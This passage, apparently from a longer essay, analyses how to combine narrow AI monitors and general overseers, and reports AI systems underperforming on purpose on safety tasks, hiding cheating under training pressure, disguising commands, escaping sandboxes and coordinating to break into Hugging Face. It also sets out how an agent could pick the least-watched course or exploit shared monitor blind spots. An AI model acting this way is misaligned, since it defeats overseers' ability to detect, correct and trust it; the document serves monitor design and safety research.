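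Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out this test for detectors that each send a yes or a no. If the detectors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. An alarm from a monitor with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f contributes log(d/f). Silence contributes log((1 − d)/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful monitor. The difference between these two is the monitor's weight in the formula that *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) gives:

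weight = log[d(1 − f) / (f(1 − d))].

The fusion centre adds up the weights of the monitors that raised an alarm and compares the sum with a threshold.

Consider two exfiltration monitors. Monitor A detects 90% of thefts with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and monitor B detects 60% with a rate of 5%. Their weights, using natural logarithms, are 6.8 and 3.4, so an alarm from A counts about twice as much. The table shows what they would flag among 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them dangerous, if their errors were independent:

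| Which monitors raise an alarm | Dangerous transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a transcript is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54 | 500 | 1,080 | 9.7% |
| A only | 36 | 9,499 | 38 | 0.38% |
| B only | 6 | 49,495 | 1.2 | 0.012% |
| Neither | 4 | 940,406 | 0.04 | 0.0004% |

Before either monitor reports, the chance of danger is 1 in 10,000. An alarm from A multiplies the odds by 90 (0.9/0.01) and one from B multiplies them by 12 (0.6/0.05). Together they multiply the odds by 1,080, which raises the chance of danger to about 10%.

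With an alarm budget of 1%, the best rule is to flag whatever A flags and ignore B. This rule catches 90% of thefts. Flagging whatever B flags as well would raise the share caught to 96%, but would flag about 6% of harmless traffic. B is still useful for deciding what to read first. Reviewers who start with the transcripts that both monitors flagged find 54 thefts in 554 transcripts. They would have to read another 9,535 transcripts to find the next 36 thefts.

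These weights would give badly wrong results for monitors that cover different hazards, because the rule treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. Suppose ten monitors each have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The exfiltration monitor raises an alarm, and the nine monitors for other hazards don't. The alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 80, but each missing alarm multiplies them by about 0.2, so together the ten results divide the odds by more than 20,000. The rule would therefore rate a transcript with correctly detected exfiltration as much safer than average, only because the agent wasn't also doing nine other dangerous things.

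For different hazards, the right calculation adds instead of multiplying. If each monitor responds only to its own hazard and the hazards don't occur together, then for rare hazards

odds of danger ≈ π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ,

where πᵢ is the share of transcripts that contain hazard i and Lᵢ is the likelihood ratio from its monitor. One large term is enough to make the sum large, so this works like a graded version of OR. An operator with several monitors for each hazard can multiply within a hazard and add across hazards, much as a reactor's instruments vote within each protective function.

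This also lets the operator compare a 7 for deception with a 7 for sabotage. If 12% of sabotage cases and 0.3% of harmless transcripts get a 7 from the sabotage monitor, a 7 has a likelihood ratio of 40. If sabotage occurs in one transcript in 100,000, a transcript that gets a 7 has about a 0.04% chance of containing it. The operator can calculate the same probability for deception, and can also multiply each probability by the damage the hazard would cause. But that requires an estimate of how common each hazard is, and enough dangerous test cases to know how often each score occurs.

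### What a yes or no leaves out

A monitor that sends only yes or no discards the difference between a transcript that barely passed the threshold and one far above it. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) notes that Chair and Varshney's rule is optimal only for the information the decisions retain.

Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that combining two identical, independent detectors with fixed thresholds can lose all the benefit of the second detector. Flagging only what both detectors flag gives fewer false alarms than one detector alone, and flagging what either flags gives more. To match one detector's false-alarm rate, f, the fusion centre has to flag every double alarm and a random half of the single ones, which gives f² + ½ × 2f(1 − f) = f. By the same calculation, the pair's detection rate is d,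 the same as one detector's.

Three or more such detectors can beat one, and so can two if each also says whether it is confident. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated what four would achieve if each had a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| What each detector sends | Combined false-alarm rate | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Yes or no, and whether it is confident | 0.13% | 99.98% |
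| Its full measurement | 0.1% | 99.98% |

One extra bit recovers almost all of the loss. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, similarly reports that four or five possible messages sometimes do nearly as well as the full data. A suspicion score from 1 to 10 is therefore probably detailed enough for most purposes. Unlike a distant radar, an AI monitor can easily send such a score, so there is little reason to combine only yes-or-no alarms.

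A developer who does use yes-or-no alarms needs to set the monitors' thresholds together. In *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, Tenney and Sandell (1981) studied two detectors that share an objective but each decide from their own measurement. The best strategy for each is to compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold. According to *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory* (Sandell, 1984), the two thresholds come from a pair of coupled equations, so neither can be set correctly without the other.

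For example, under an AND rule with a 1% budget, each of the three exfiltration monitors should flag 21.5% of harmless transcripts, which would make it useless alone. Tsitsiklis warns that the best message for a sensor to send can be a very poor decision in its own right. A team that tunes its monitor to perform best by itself will therefore often choose the wrong threshold for the system.

Adding the three monitors' scores would do better than any of the voting rules. In the bell-curve model with independent errors, adding scores detects 99.9% of thefts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 99.1% for a majority vote, so it misses about a tenth as many. It also helps when several monitors give a transcript a slightly suspicious score but none gives it a score high enough to trigger an alarm.

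### When the monitors' reports are correlated

All of these gains shrink if the monitors tend to be wrong together. If the errors in the three exfiltration monitors' scores had a correlation of 0.4, adding the scores would detect 96% of thefts instead of 99.9%.

Agreement between monitors is also weaker evidence of danger when their false alarms are correlated. In the example with monitors A and B, B flags 60% of the thefts that A flags but only 5% of A's false alarms, so its agreement multiplies the odds of danger by 12. If B instead flagged half of A's false alarms, perhaps because both react to legitimate security work, its agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.2 (60%/50%), and the chance of danger after two alarms would be about 1% instead of 10%.

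If B flagged 80% of A's false alarms, B's agreement with A would be evidence that a transcript was safe. A transcript that both monitors flagged would have a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.8% for one that only A flagged. An operator who assumed the monitors were independent would send reviewers first to the transcripts that both flagged, even though those would be less likely to be dangerous.

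*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extended Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated decisions, so in principle the fusion rule can correct for this. But the extended rule needs the correlations within every pair of detectors, every group of three, and so on up to the whole set. For ten monitors, that is 1,013 correlations for dangerous transcripts and another 1,013 for harmless ones. No developer has enough examples of sabotage to estimate them all.

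Even the individual detection and false-alarm rates may be unknown. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a method that estimates them during use by comparing each detector's decisions with the combined decision of the others. Its weakness for AI monitors is that if all of them miss the same theft, the method counts each miss as a correct decision.

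A simpler approach is to adjust how many monitors must agree. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) tested this on radios that jointly sense whether a channel is in use. The algorithm varied k in a k-out-of-n rule without being given the correlations. It came close to the best possible rule and usually beat both OR and AND. An operator could choose k for a group of redundant monitors similarly, but would need test cases that resemble real attacks.

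Correlation also changes what monitors should report. Tsitsiklis gives an example in which two sensors always see the same evidence, which comes in four levels of increasing suspicion, and each can send only yes or no. If each reports whether the level is above its own threshold, their messages can divide the levels into at most three groups. If one reports whether the level is 1 or 2, and the other whether it is 1 or 3, the fusion centre can identify all four levels.

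The second sensor helps more when it tests for something different than when it gives another rating of how suspicious the evidence is. This modestly favours narrow monitors, which test the same transcript for different things. But finding the best tests is hard in general. Tsitsiklis shows that the design problem is NP-complete even for two dependent sensors that send yes-or-no messages, so probably no efficient method always solves it.

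Correlation isn't always harmful. In *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026), several radio receivers average their readings to detect anomalies. If a strong anomaly is more likely to reach several receivers at once, averaging can become less useful. If the anomaly is weak, the same correlation can't reduce the chance of detecting it, because one receiver's reading alone would not lift the average above the threshold. Similarly, faint signs of a theft are easier to catch if they appear in several monitors' scores for the same transcript.

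### A break-even comparison

The earlier calculations of how much coverage a set of specialists needs left out the cost of sharing an alarm budget. To include it, let c be the set's coverage and s its detection rate on the hazards it covers, measured after the operator has tightened the thresholds. The set also catches a share a of the dangerous behaviour outside its coverage by accident, for example when an agent commits an unlisted offence and lies about it. If a general overseer with the same total false-alarm rate detects a share g of all dangerous behaviour, the narrow set wins if

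c × s + (1 − c) × a > g.

The following numbers are invented. Ten specialists each detect 95% of their own hazard at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Sharing a total budget of 1% reduces this to 80%, which is about what the bell-curve model predicts. The set catches 10% of unlisted dangers by accident. One version of the overseer detects 65% of everything, and another detects 65% of listed hazards but only 40% of unlisted ones:

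| Coverage of the narrow set | Narrow set detects | Overseer equally good on all hazards | Overseer weaker on unlisted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 73% | 65% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 66% | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 59% | 65% | 57.5% |
| 60% | 52% | 65% | 55% |
| 50% | 45% | 65% | 52.5% |

The narrow set outperforms the first overseer if its coverage is above 79%, which is (0.65 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10). It scores 15 percentage points higher than the second overseer on listed hazards and 30 points lower on unlisted ones, so it matches or beats that overseer only if listed hazards are at least twice as common as unlisted ones, which means coverage of at least 67%.

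The result depends heavily on how much detection the specialists lose when their thresholds are tightened. If each detected 80% at a 1% false-alarm rate, as in the earlier example, sharing the false-alarm budget would reduce this to 53%. The set would then detect less than either overseer, even with complete coverage. In the bell-curve model, ten specialists with complete coverage must each detect about 87% at a 1% false-alarm rate to match an overseer that detects 65%.

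Overlapping false alarms would help the narrow set, though they make voting less useful. If the ten monitors flagged enough of the same harmless transcripts to allow each a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, their detection rate would be about 86%, and the coverage they need to match the first overseer would fall from 79% to 72%.

The operator can also divide the budget unevenly. If exfiltration made up half the danger the set covers, giving its monitor half the budget would raise the set's average detection rate on listed hazards from 81% to 84% in the bell-curve model. But this lowers the detection rate for the rarer hazards, which is a mistake if one of them could do far more damage.

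A developer using real numbers has to measure detection at false-alarm rates of around 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless transcripts produce only about ten false alarms, so chance alone could easily put the estimate of the false-alarm rate off by a third. Testing on 1,000,000 transcripts would reduce the likely error to about 3%. However, more harmless traffic does not make the estimate of coverage more precise, and in this example a drop in coverage from 80% to 70% is enough to change which design performs better.

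## When the monitored model tries to avoid detection

All the detection rates so far have been averages over dangerous cases, and nobody picked those cases to exploit the monitors' weaknesses. An agent that wants to avoid detection would choose its actions with those weaknesses in mind. The fifth premise in the argument for narrow monitors is that such an agent finds many monitors harder to evade than one. Advocates of a general overseer reply that the agent can act in ways that none of the narrow monitors covers.

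### Accidental and chosen misses

A monitor can miss a dangerous action by accident, or because the agent chose that action expecting the monitor to handle it badly. Suppose a monitor catches every theft except one kind, which makes up 5% of thefts. Its detection rate is 95%, but that rate falls to zero against an agent that knows about the exception and can use it.

Published detection rates mostly describe misses that the monitored model did not deliberately cause. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but did not put the detectors under adversarial pressure. The paper acknowledges that stronger claims about reliability may need contests in which one team trains models against another team's detectors. Even without such a contest, detectors could do substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

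### The least-watched course of action

Suppose an agent can reach the same goal in four ways, A to D. The table gives invented detection rates for four monitoring systems, all with the same total false-alarm rate:

| System | A | B | C | D | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general overseer | 70% | 65% | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Four specialists, one for each course | 90% | 85% | 80% | 35% | 72.5% | 35% |
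| Two broad monitors that miss the same cases | 80% | 40% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Two broad monitors that are weak in different places | 88% | 88% | 85% | 85% | 86.5% | 85% |

The average matters if the agent picks a course without regard to the monitors, and on that measure the specialists easily beat the overseer. But if the agent picks the least-watched course, only the last column matters, and the specialists come last. Their strength on A, B and C doesn't help, because the agent chooses D, where it faces a single weak monitor.

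The last two rows show that a second monitor helps only if it catches cases the first one misses. In both rows, the first monitor detects 80%, 40%, 70% and 50% on the four courses. In the third row, the second monitor has the same rates and misses the same cases, so it adds nothing. In the fourth, it detects 40%, 80%, 50% and 70%, and its misses on each course are unrelated to the first monitor's. On course B, for example, both monitors miss 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, of cases. Each monitor averages only 60% across the four courses, but together they detect at least 85% on every course, so the agent has no weakly monitored course to choose.

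A developer who has specialist monitors can raise the minimum detection rate by adding a second monitor for the hazard they detect least well. If the second monitor catches half of what the first one misses, detection on D rises from 35% to 67.5%. Adding it to A instead raises the average slightly and leaves the minimum at 35%. Similarly, giving the most common hazard a larger share of the alarm budget raises average detection, as in the earlier example, but a strategic agent would respond by choosing a rarer hazard.

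Whether the minimum is high enough to deter the agent depends on its incentives. If the agent gains G from an undetected act and loses L when caught, it expects to gain from acting when (1 − p)G > pL, where p is the chance of detection. Detection therefore deters the agent if p is above G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the specialists deter A, B and C but not D, and only the last system deters everything. Nobody knows what G and L would be for an AI agent, or whether it would weigh them like this. L may be small for an agent that expects to be retrained soon anyway.

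The argument also assumes that the four courses of action are interchangeable. An agent that wants a copy of a database gains nothing from sabotage, even if the sabotage monitor is weak. The minimum should therefore be taken over only the actions that serve a particular goal. Dividing the work among narrow monitors looks better when each goal can be reached in only one way, but much worse if the developer's list omits one of the ways.

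### Reliability arguments against an intelligent opponent

Much of the evidence for redundancy comes from research on accidental software failures, and many security specialists doubt that it applies to deliberate attacks. They usually object that an attacker who can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two. They also doubt that probabilities mean much when the attacker knows what it is doing.

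Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answer the second doubt by noting that the attacker doesn't fully know the system and the system's owner doesn't know when or how the next attack will come. Because successful attacks are uncertain events to the owner, the owner still needs probabilities to compare designs, even if the estimates are partly expert judgement.

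They answer the first doubt by saying that the benefit of adding servers depends on the attack. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each of N servers, the attack takes N times the effort. If all the servers share a flaw, the extra ones add almost no effort. And if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, adding servers makes the set less secure.

Twenty monitors made by giving one language model twenty prompts can share a flaw, so an action that gets past one may get past them all. Using different models only partly solves this, because their errors are correlated too. Using the agent's own model as the monitor is probably worse, because the agent may be able to predict how the monitor will judge an action from its own judgment of that action. Monitoring can also fail if any one monitor can clear a transcript, because the agent then only has to mislead that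 monitor.

Littlewood and Strigini also apply the covariance equation for software versions to pairs of detectors. The averages are then taken over the mix of attacks instead of the inputs a program receives. Attackers control this mix, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so an average measured on last year's attacks may be a poor estimate of next year's.

They recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack. These measurements also give a minimum detection rate that holds even if the detectors' misses are related, because two detectors together can't miss more of a category than the better one does. In the last row of the table, the better monitor for each course misses 20% of A and B and 30% of C and D, so the pair detects at least 70% of every course, whatever mix the agent chooses. That is below the 85% calculated with unrelated misses, but a developer needs much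 less evidence to rely on it.

The bound holds only for the average case within a category. An agent that can choose among categories can presumably also choose the case within one that is hardest to detect. Narrower categories reduce this problem, but each needs its own test cases, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that the chance of missing each particular attack is unknowable in practice.

Defences can be made diverse through separate development, different methods, or tailored diversity, which means choosing each defence to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Tailored diversity is the best argument for using narrow monitors against a model that tries to avoid detection, provided that the monitors cover one another's weak points and not just separate hazards.

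### What the agent knows about its monitors

An agent can choose the least-watched course only if it knows which one that is. Against the four specialists in the table, an agent with full knowledge faces a detection rate of 35%, and one that picks at random faces 72.5%. If it identifies the weak course half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, it faces 60%. Against the well-matched pair in the last row, full knowledge only lowers the rate from 86.5% to 85%. A division of labour therefore depends more heavily on keeping the agent from learning which course is least watched.

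Agents can also be wrong about who is watching them. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would audit their transcripts, and considered ways to tamper with the record. Hochberg (2026) reports in *Fixed or just hidden?* that they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, and that the agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning.

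That case shows why it helps to have monitors that read different evidence. Making the commands look harmless doesn't change the reasoning, and an agent that is careful about what it writes may still leave traces in its activations or in network logs that it can't edit. To avoid detection, it has to get past all the monitors at once. But the reasoning exposed these agents only because they didn't try to hide it.

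### When written reasoning reveals less

In December 2026, UK AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control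 as a safeguard.

The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, as we would expect if each step carries some risk of detection. If that risk were 20% and independent for each step, an agent would get through one step undetected 80% of the time but ten steps only 11% of the time.

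Much of the decline seems to come from ordinary progress, not an intention to hide anything. OpenAI found that models which predict text better after pretraining, the first stage of training, also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that later training can increase their control over what they write. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. That matters because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

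Which design loses more detection probably depends less on each monitor's breadth than on what it reads. A general overseer's main advantage is that it can distinguish a theft from a backup the user asked for, often using the agent's stated plan as the best evidence. A narrow exfiltration monitor that checks where data went can keep working without the plan, but a narrow deception monitor that reads text needs the agent's reasoning as much as the overseer does. A set of specialists would therefore keep most of its detection on some hazards and lose much of it on others, so its lowest detection rate on any hazard would fall more than its average rate.

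Activation probes are the natural replacement, and a set of narrow monitors often includes them already, so an overseer that reads only text would then lose more than the set would. But a developer could also give the overseer a probe's scores or train a broad probe. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues regard methods that read a model's internal states as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

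### Training a model against its monitors

Developers can try to train out misbehaviour by penalising a model whenever a monitor flags it, but the model can then reduce its penalties either by behaving better or by becoming harder to detect. Hochberg describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model watched for cheating and triggered a penalty. With prolonged training, the first model went on cheating but stopped revealing its intent. The model needn't have planned this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, and undetected cheating earned more than detected cheating.

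Hochberg's mathematical model gives the conditions. Cheating on a task earns a reward of 1 and costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability dO and concealed cheating with the lower probability dK, and detected cheating earns nothing. Open cheating then pays 1 − dO − k on average, and concealed cheating pays 1 − dK − k − c. Concealment pays better than open cheating if

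dO − dK > c.

On a task the model can't solve honestly, where giving up pays zero, the penalty stops concealed cheating only if

dK > 1 − c − k.

With k = 0.05, c = 0.1, dO = 0.9 and dK = 0.3, open cheating yields a net gain of 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.55, so training favours concealment. If the model switches to concealment but cheats as often as before, the monitor raises two-thirds fewer alarms. The monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheating to make it a net loss.

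Hochberg shows that both conditions have the same form when several monitors are combined, so adding monitors doesn't by itself solve the problem. If each monitor catches 30% of concealed cheating and their misses are independent, three together catch 66%, which is too little, and six catch 88%, which is enough. If they miss the same cases, six may catch no more than one would. If the monitors divide up the work, only one of the six may be looking for cheating.

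Training can also turn a small gap in detection into a large one. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to decide which of a model's answers went to an expensive, reliable labeller. The rest went to a cheap labeller, simulated to prefer convincing lies to the truth. Even with the detector set to catch 99% of lies, 14% of the largest model's answers after training were deceptive and went undetected.

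The same study also gives some reason for optimism. The figure for the smallest model was 34%, so the method worked better as models grew. The researchers avoided using the detector directly as a penalty during reinforcement learning, and they cite other work in which a strong enough limit on how far training could change the model prevented concealment. Training against a monitor can therefore produce honesty. But when the detector's training data didn't match the task, its false alarms could rise to impractical levels.

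A developer can't tell from a falling alarm rate whether the model has stopped misbehaving or learned to evade the monitor. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews cases in which a monitored score fell while the behaviour persisted. Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one that the developer uses neither in training nor in choosing which version to release. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and each monitor catches 90 of them. After training, the training monitor flags only ten runs. If the independent monitor also flags about ten, the cheating has probably stopped. If it flags 60, the model has mostly learned to evade the training monitor.

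The test works only if the independent monitor is better at detecting concealed cheating. Keeping that monitor out of training may not fully protect it. According to the same review, training on a model's outputs alone can also lead the model to obscure its reasoning, and this can carry over to other tasks.

Some remedies don't give the model an incentive to hide its cheating. A developer can repair the flaw that made cheating possible, so that cheating earns no reward whether or not a monitor detects it, or reward the model for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task. OpenAI doesn't change the training rewards of samples that its misalignment monitors flag, citing the risk that the model would learn to conceal its behaviour. Developers still depend on monitors to find the flaws, so repairs may also leave in place the kinds of cheating that monitors can't detect.

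A developer with a single general overseer has to choose between training the monitored model against it and keeping it as an independent check. With many monitors, the developer can train against some and keep the others as checks. But if all the monitors run on the same base model, a monitored model that learns to evade the first group may also evade the second.

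## Layered systems that use both designs

A developer can combine narrow monitors with a general overseer, usually in a cascade, a sequence of monitors in which one that uses little compute selects transcripts for one that uses more. Narrow probes might check every transcript and forward the most suspicious to a general overseer, which forwards the worst of those to people.

The main reason for this order is to save compute. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compared probes with asking a language model whether a text contained what the monitor was meant to detect. Asking was a reasonable method when compute was plentiful, but probes with enough training data could do substantially better. When compute was scarce, the best probes used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features,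 only a few of which are active at once.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them dangerous, a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate caught 80 dangerous transcripts and raised 9,999 false alarms. Suppose that monitor is a general overseer, and the developer puts a set of probes in front of it. The probes forward 90% of dangerous transcripts and 2% of harmless ones, so the overseer reads about 20,000 transcripts. If its two rates stay the same, it catches 72 dangerous transcripts and raises about 200 false alarms, so 26% of its alarms are real instead of 0.8%. If the probes cost a thousandth as much per transcript as the overseer, the whole system costs about 2% as much as before.

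The overseer's false-alarm rate will probably rise, because the probes forward the harmless transcripts that look most dangerous. If the overseer flags 10% of those, it raises 2,000 false alarms and only 3.5% of its alarms are real.

The overseer also never sees the ten dangerous transcripts that the probes fail to forward. If the first stage forwards a share r of dangerous cases, the system can't catch more than r of them, however good the later stages are. An operator can loosen this limit by also forwarding a random sample of what the first stage would have dropped. With a 5% sample, the average share of dangerous cases that reach the second stage is

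r + 0.05(1 − r).

| Forwarded by the first stage (r) | Reach the second stage with a 5% sample | Caught if the second stage detects 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 42% |
| 70% | 71.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 72% |
| 99% | 99.05% | 79% |

The sample hardly improves detection. With r at 90%, the overseer has to read another 49,000 transcripts per million, which more than triples the cost of the system. Those extra transcripts include an average of 0.5 dangerous ones.

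If an agent has learned to fool the probes, though, the random sample may be the only protection left. The agent can't change its behaviour to avoid being sampled. It faces a 4% chance of detection in each run (5% × 80%), so if the runs are independent, the overseer has a 56% chance of catching it at least once in twenty runs.

The sample also provides an estimate of what the first stage misses. The operator counts the dangerous transcripts in the sample and multiplies by 20. In the example the right answer is ten, but the estimate can only be a multiple of 20:

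| Dangerous transcripts in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 20 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 40 or more |

These figures assume that the second stage recognises every dangerous transcript it reads. Even then, a sample with no dangerous transcripts is weak evidence that the first stage misses few cases. If the first stage had missed M cases, the sample would contain none of them with probability 0.95ᴹ, which stays above 5% until M reaches 59. An operator who finds nothing therefore can't rule out 58 misses, in which case the first stage would forward only 61% of dangerous cases (90 out of 148), not 90%.

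More traffic makes the estimate more precise, but slowly. Its standard error, as a share of the true number of misses M, is √(0.95 / (0.05 × M)), which is 138% for ten misses and 14% for 1,000. Reaching 1,000 misses at the same rate would take 100 million transcripts, and the agent and the probes may both have changed by the time an operator has collected that many.

The operator could instead spend most of the extra reading on transcripts that scored just below the probes' threshold. If seven of the ten misses were among the 40,000 highest-scoring transcripts that the probes dropped, reading all of those would find up to seven, compared with an average of half a miss for the random sample. But this would leave little reading for transcripts that the probes scored as entirely safe, which would include those of an agent that had learned to fool the probes. A sensible plan would combine some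 reading near the threshold with some random sampling.

### Why shared blind spots matter less in a cascade

When any monitor can raise an alarm, a second monitor is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. A cascade reverses this, because a dangerous case has to get through every stage before anyone acts on it. Consider two monitors that each detect 80% of dangerous cases:

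| How their misses are related | Either can raise an alarm | The first decides what the second reads |
|---|---|---|
| They miss the same cases | 80% | 80% |
| Their misses are unrelated | 96% | 64% |
| They never miss the same case | 100% | 60% |

The first stage of a cascade should agree with the overseer about which cases are dangerous and differ mainly in using less compute. A probe that detects lies that leave no sign in the text is a poor first stage for an overseer that reads only text, because the overseer will find nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm. Such a probe should be able to alert people directly, or pass its score to the overseer along with the transcript.

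Narrow monitors also make a poor first stage if the overseer reads only what they forward. Suppose they forward 90% of the hazards on the developer's list and, by accident, 10% of unlisted ones. Adding the 5% sample raises the share of unlisted hazards that reach the overseer to 14.5%. If the overseer detects 65% of the hazards it reads, the system catches about 9% of unlisted hazards, compared with 65% if the overseer read everything.

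A broad first stage avoids this. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used a very general signal, which was whether the user became more upset during a conversation with ChatGPT. Reasoning models searched past conversations for this signal, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that could explain it. In one case, a user wanted a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the macro deleted entire rows without a backup. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became obvious only when the user complained. Other conversations contained mistakes that the user apparently never noticed.

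The judges reproduced known differences between versions of ChatGPT without a list of failures to look for. Better models detected problems more accurately, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3, and o3 ahead of o1. GPT-5 also came closer to human experts in rating how serious each problem was.

However, a worsening in the user's mood is too weak a signal to decide alone which conversations the overseer reads. Conversations in which it occurred were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations, reading only those would find about 18% of the violations (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9)). The signal is also missing when an agent works for hours without a user. Anthropic's self-assessment looks like a better broad first stage, because it takes little enough compute to run on every conversation and isn't limited to a fixed list of hazards.

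### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's October 2026 account of its internal monitoring lists four numbered layers and a final stage:

1. Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
2. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
3. Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
4. Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
5. People respond to what the layers find.

The stages are ordered from least to most work per transcript. A probe does a short calculation on activations the agent has already produced, a reviewing model has to read the transcript, and an investigating agent can take many steps to follow up a suspicion. The system is meant to let people step in before an incident escalates, so the later stages also have to be fast.

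A long chain of monitors can lose many dangerous cases even if each stage loses few. If each of five stages passed on 95% of the dangerous cases it received, only 77% would get through all five. Developers need to test the whole chain together, because they can't calculate this figure from separate tests of each stage. A later stage receives only the cases that earlier stages forward, and those may be easier than average.

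OpenAI evaluates its system by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having red teams try to get past the monitors.

Recorded incidents are realistic, but they are only the ones somebody noticed, so a test set made only of these will tend to overstate how well the system detects the kind nobody notices. Simulated attacks (red-teaming) can fill some of the gap if their designers think of the right ones. An audit of ordinary traffic can find dangers that neither the monitors nor the designers expected, but like the 5% sample, it has too few dangerous cases. Of the three methods, red-teaming comes closest to measuring the system's lowest detection rate, which matters against an agent that looks for weak points.

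Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

A cascade that forwards suspicious transcripts is badly suited to catching an agent that deliberately holds back. Stealing data requires an action that a monitor can flag, but holding back may only require the agent to stop looking for a flaw a little early, so each transcript could pass for an honest failure. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 planted flaws in ordinary software and only 30 of 100 in safety tools, although the two sets are equally hard for people. The difference is strong evidence of holding back, but no threshold for forwarding individual transcripts would reveal it. A developer would need a narrow test that compares results across tasks.

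### Alarms before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how a layered system can fail even when parts of it work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training in May. An agent that should have been working alone left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. The agents gradually turned Artifactory into a message board and also found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

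| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who later led the security response didn't understand that agents were coordinating |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents moving through the network with the board's help | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
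| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents brought Artifactory down | The security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alarm. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board in the rebuilt service. They used it to share stolen or exposed passwords and access keys, and they took control of Hugging Face servers on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

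The first three failures came after somebody or something had noticed the activity. The human response is one more stage in the calculation. If monitors catch 72% of dangerous cases but staff act on only half of the true alarms, the system stops 36%. The June decision may look more obviously wrong now than it did then, because the agents' assigned task was to hack software and staff had to distinguish hacking that was part of the test from hacking that wasn't.

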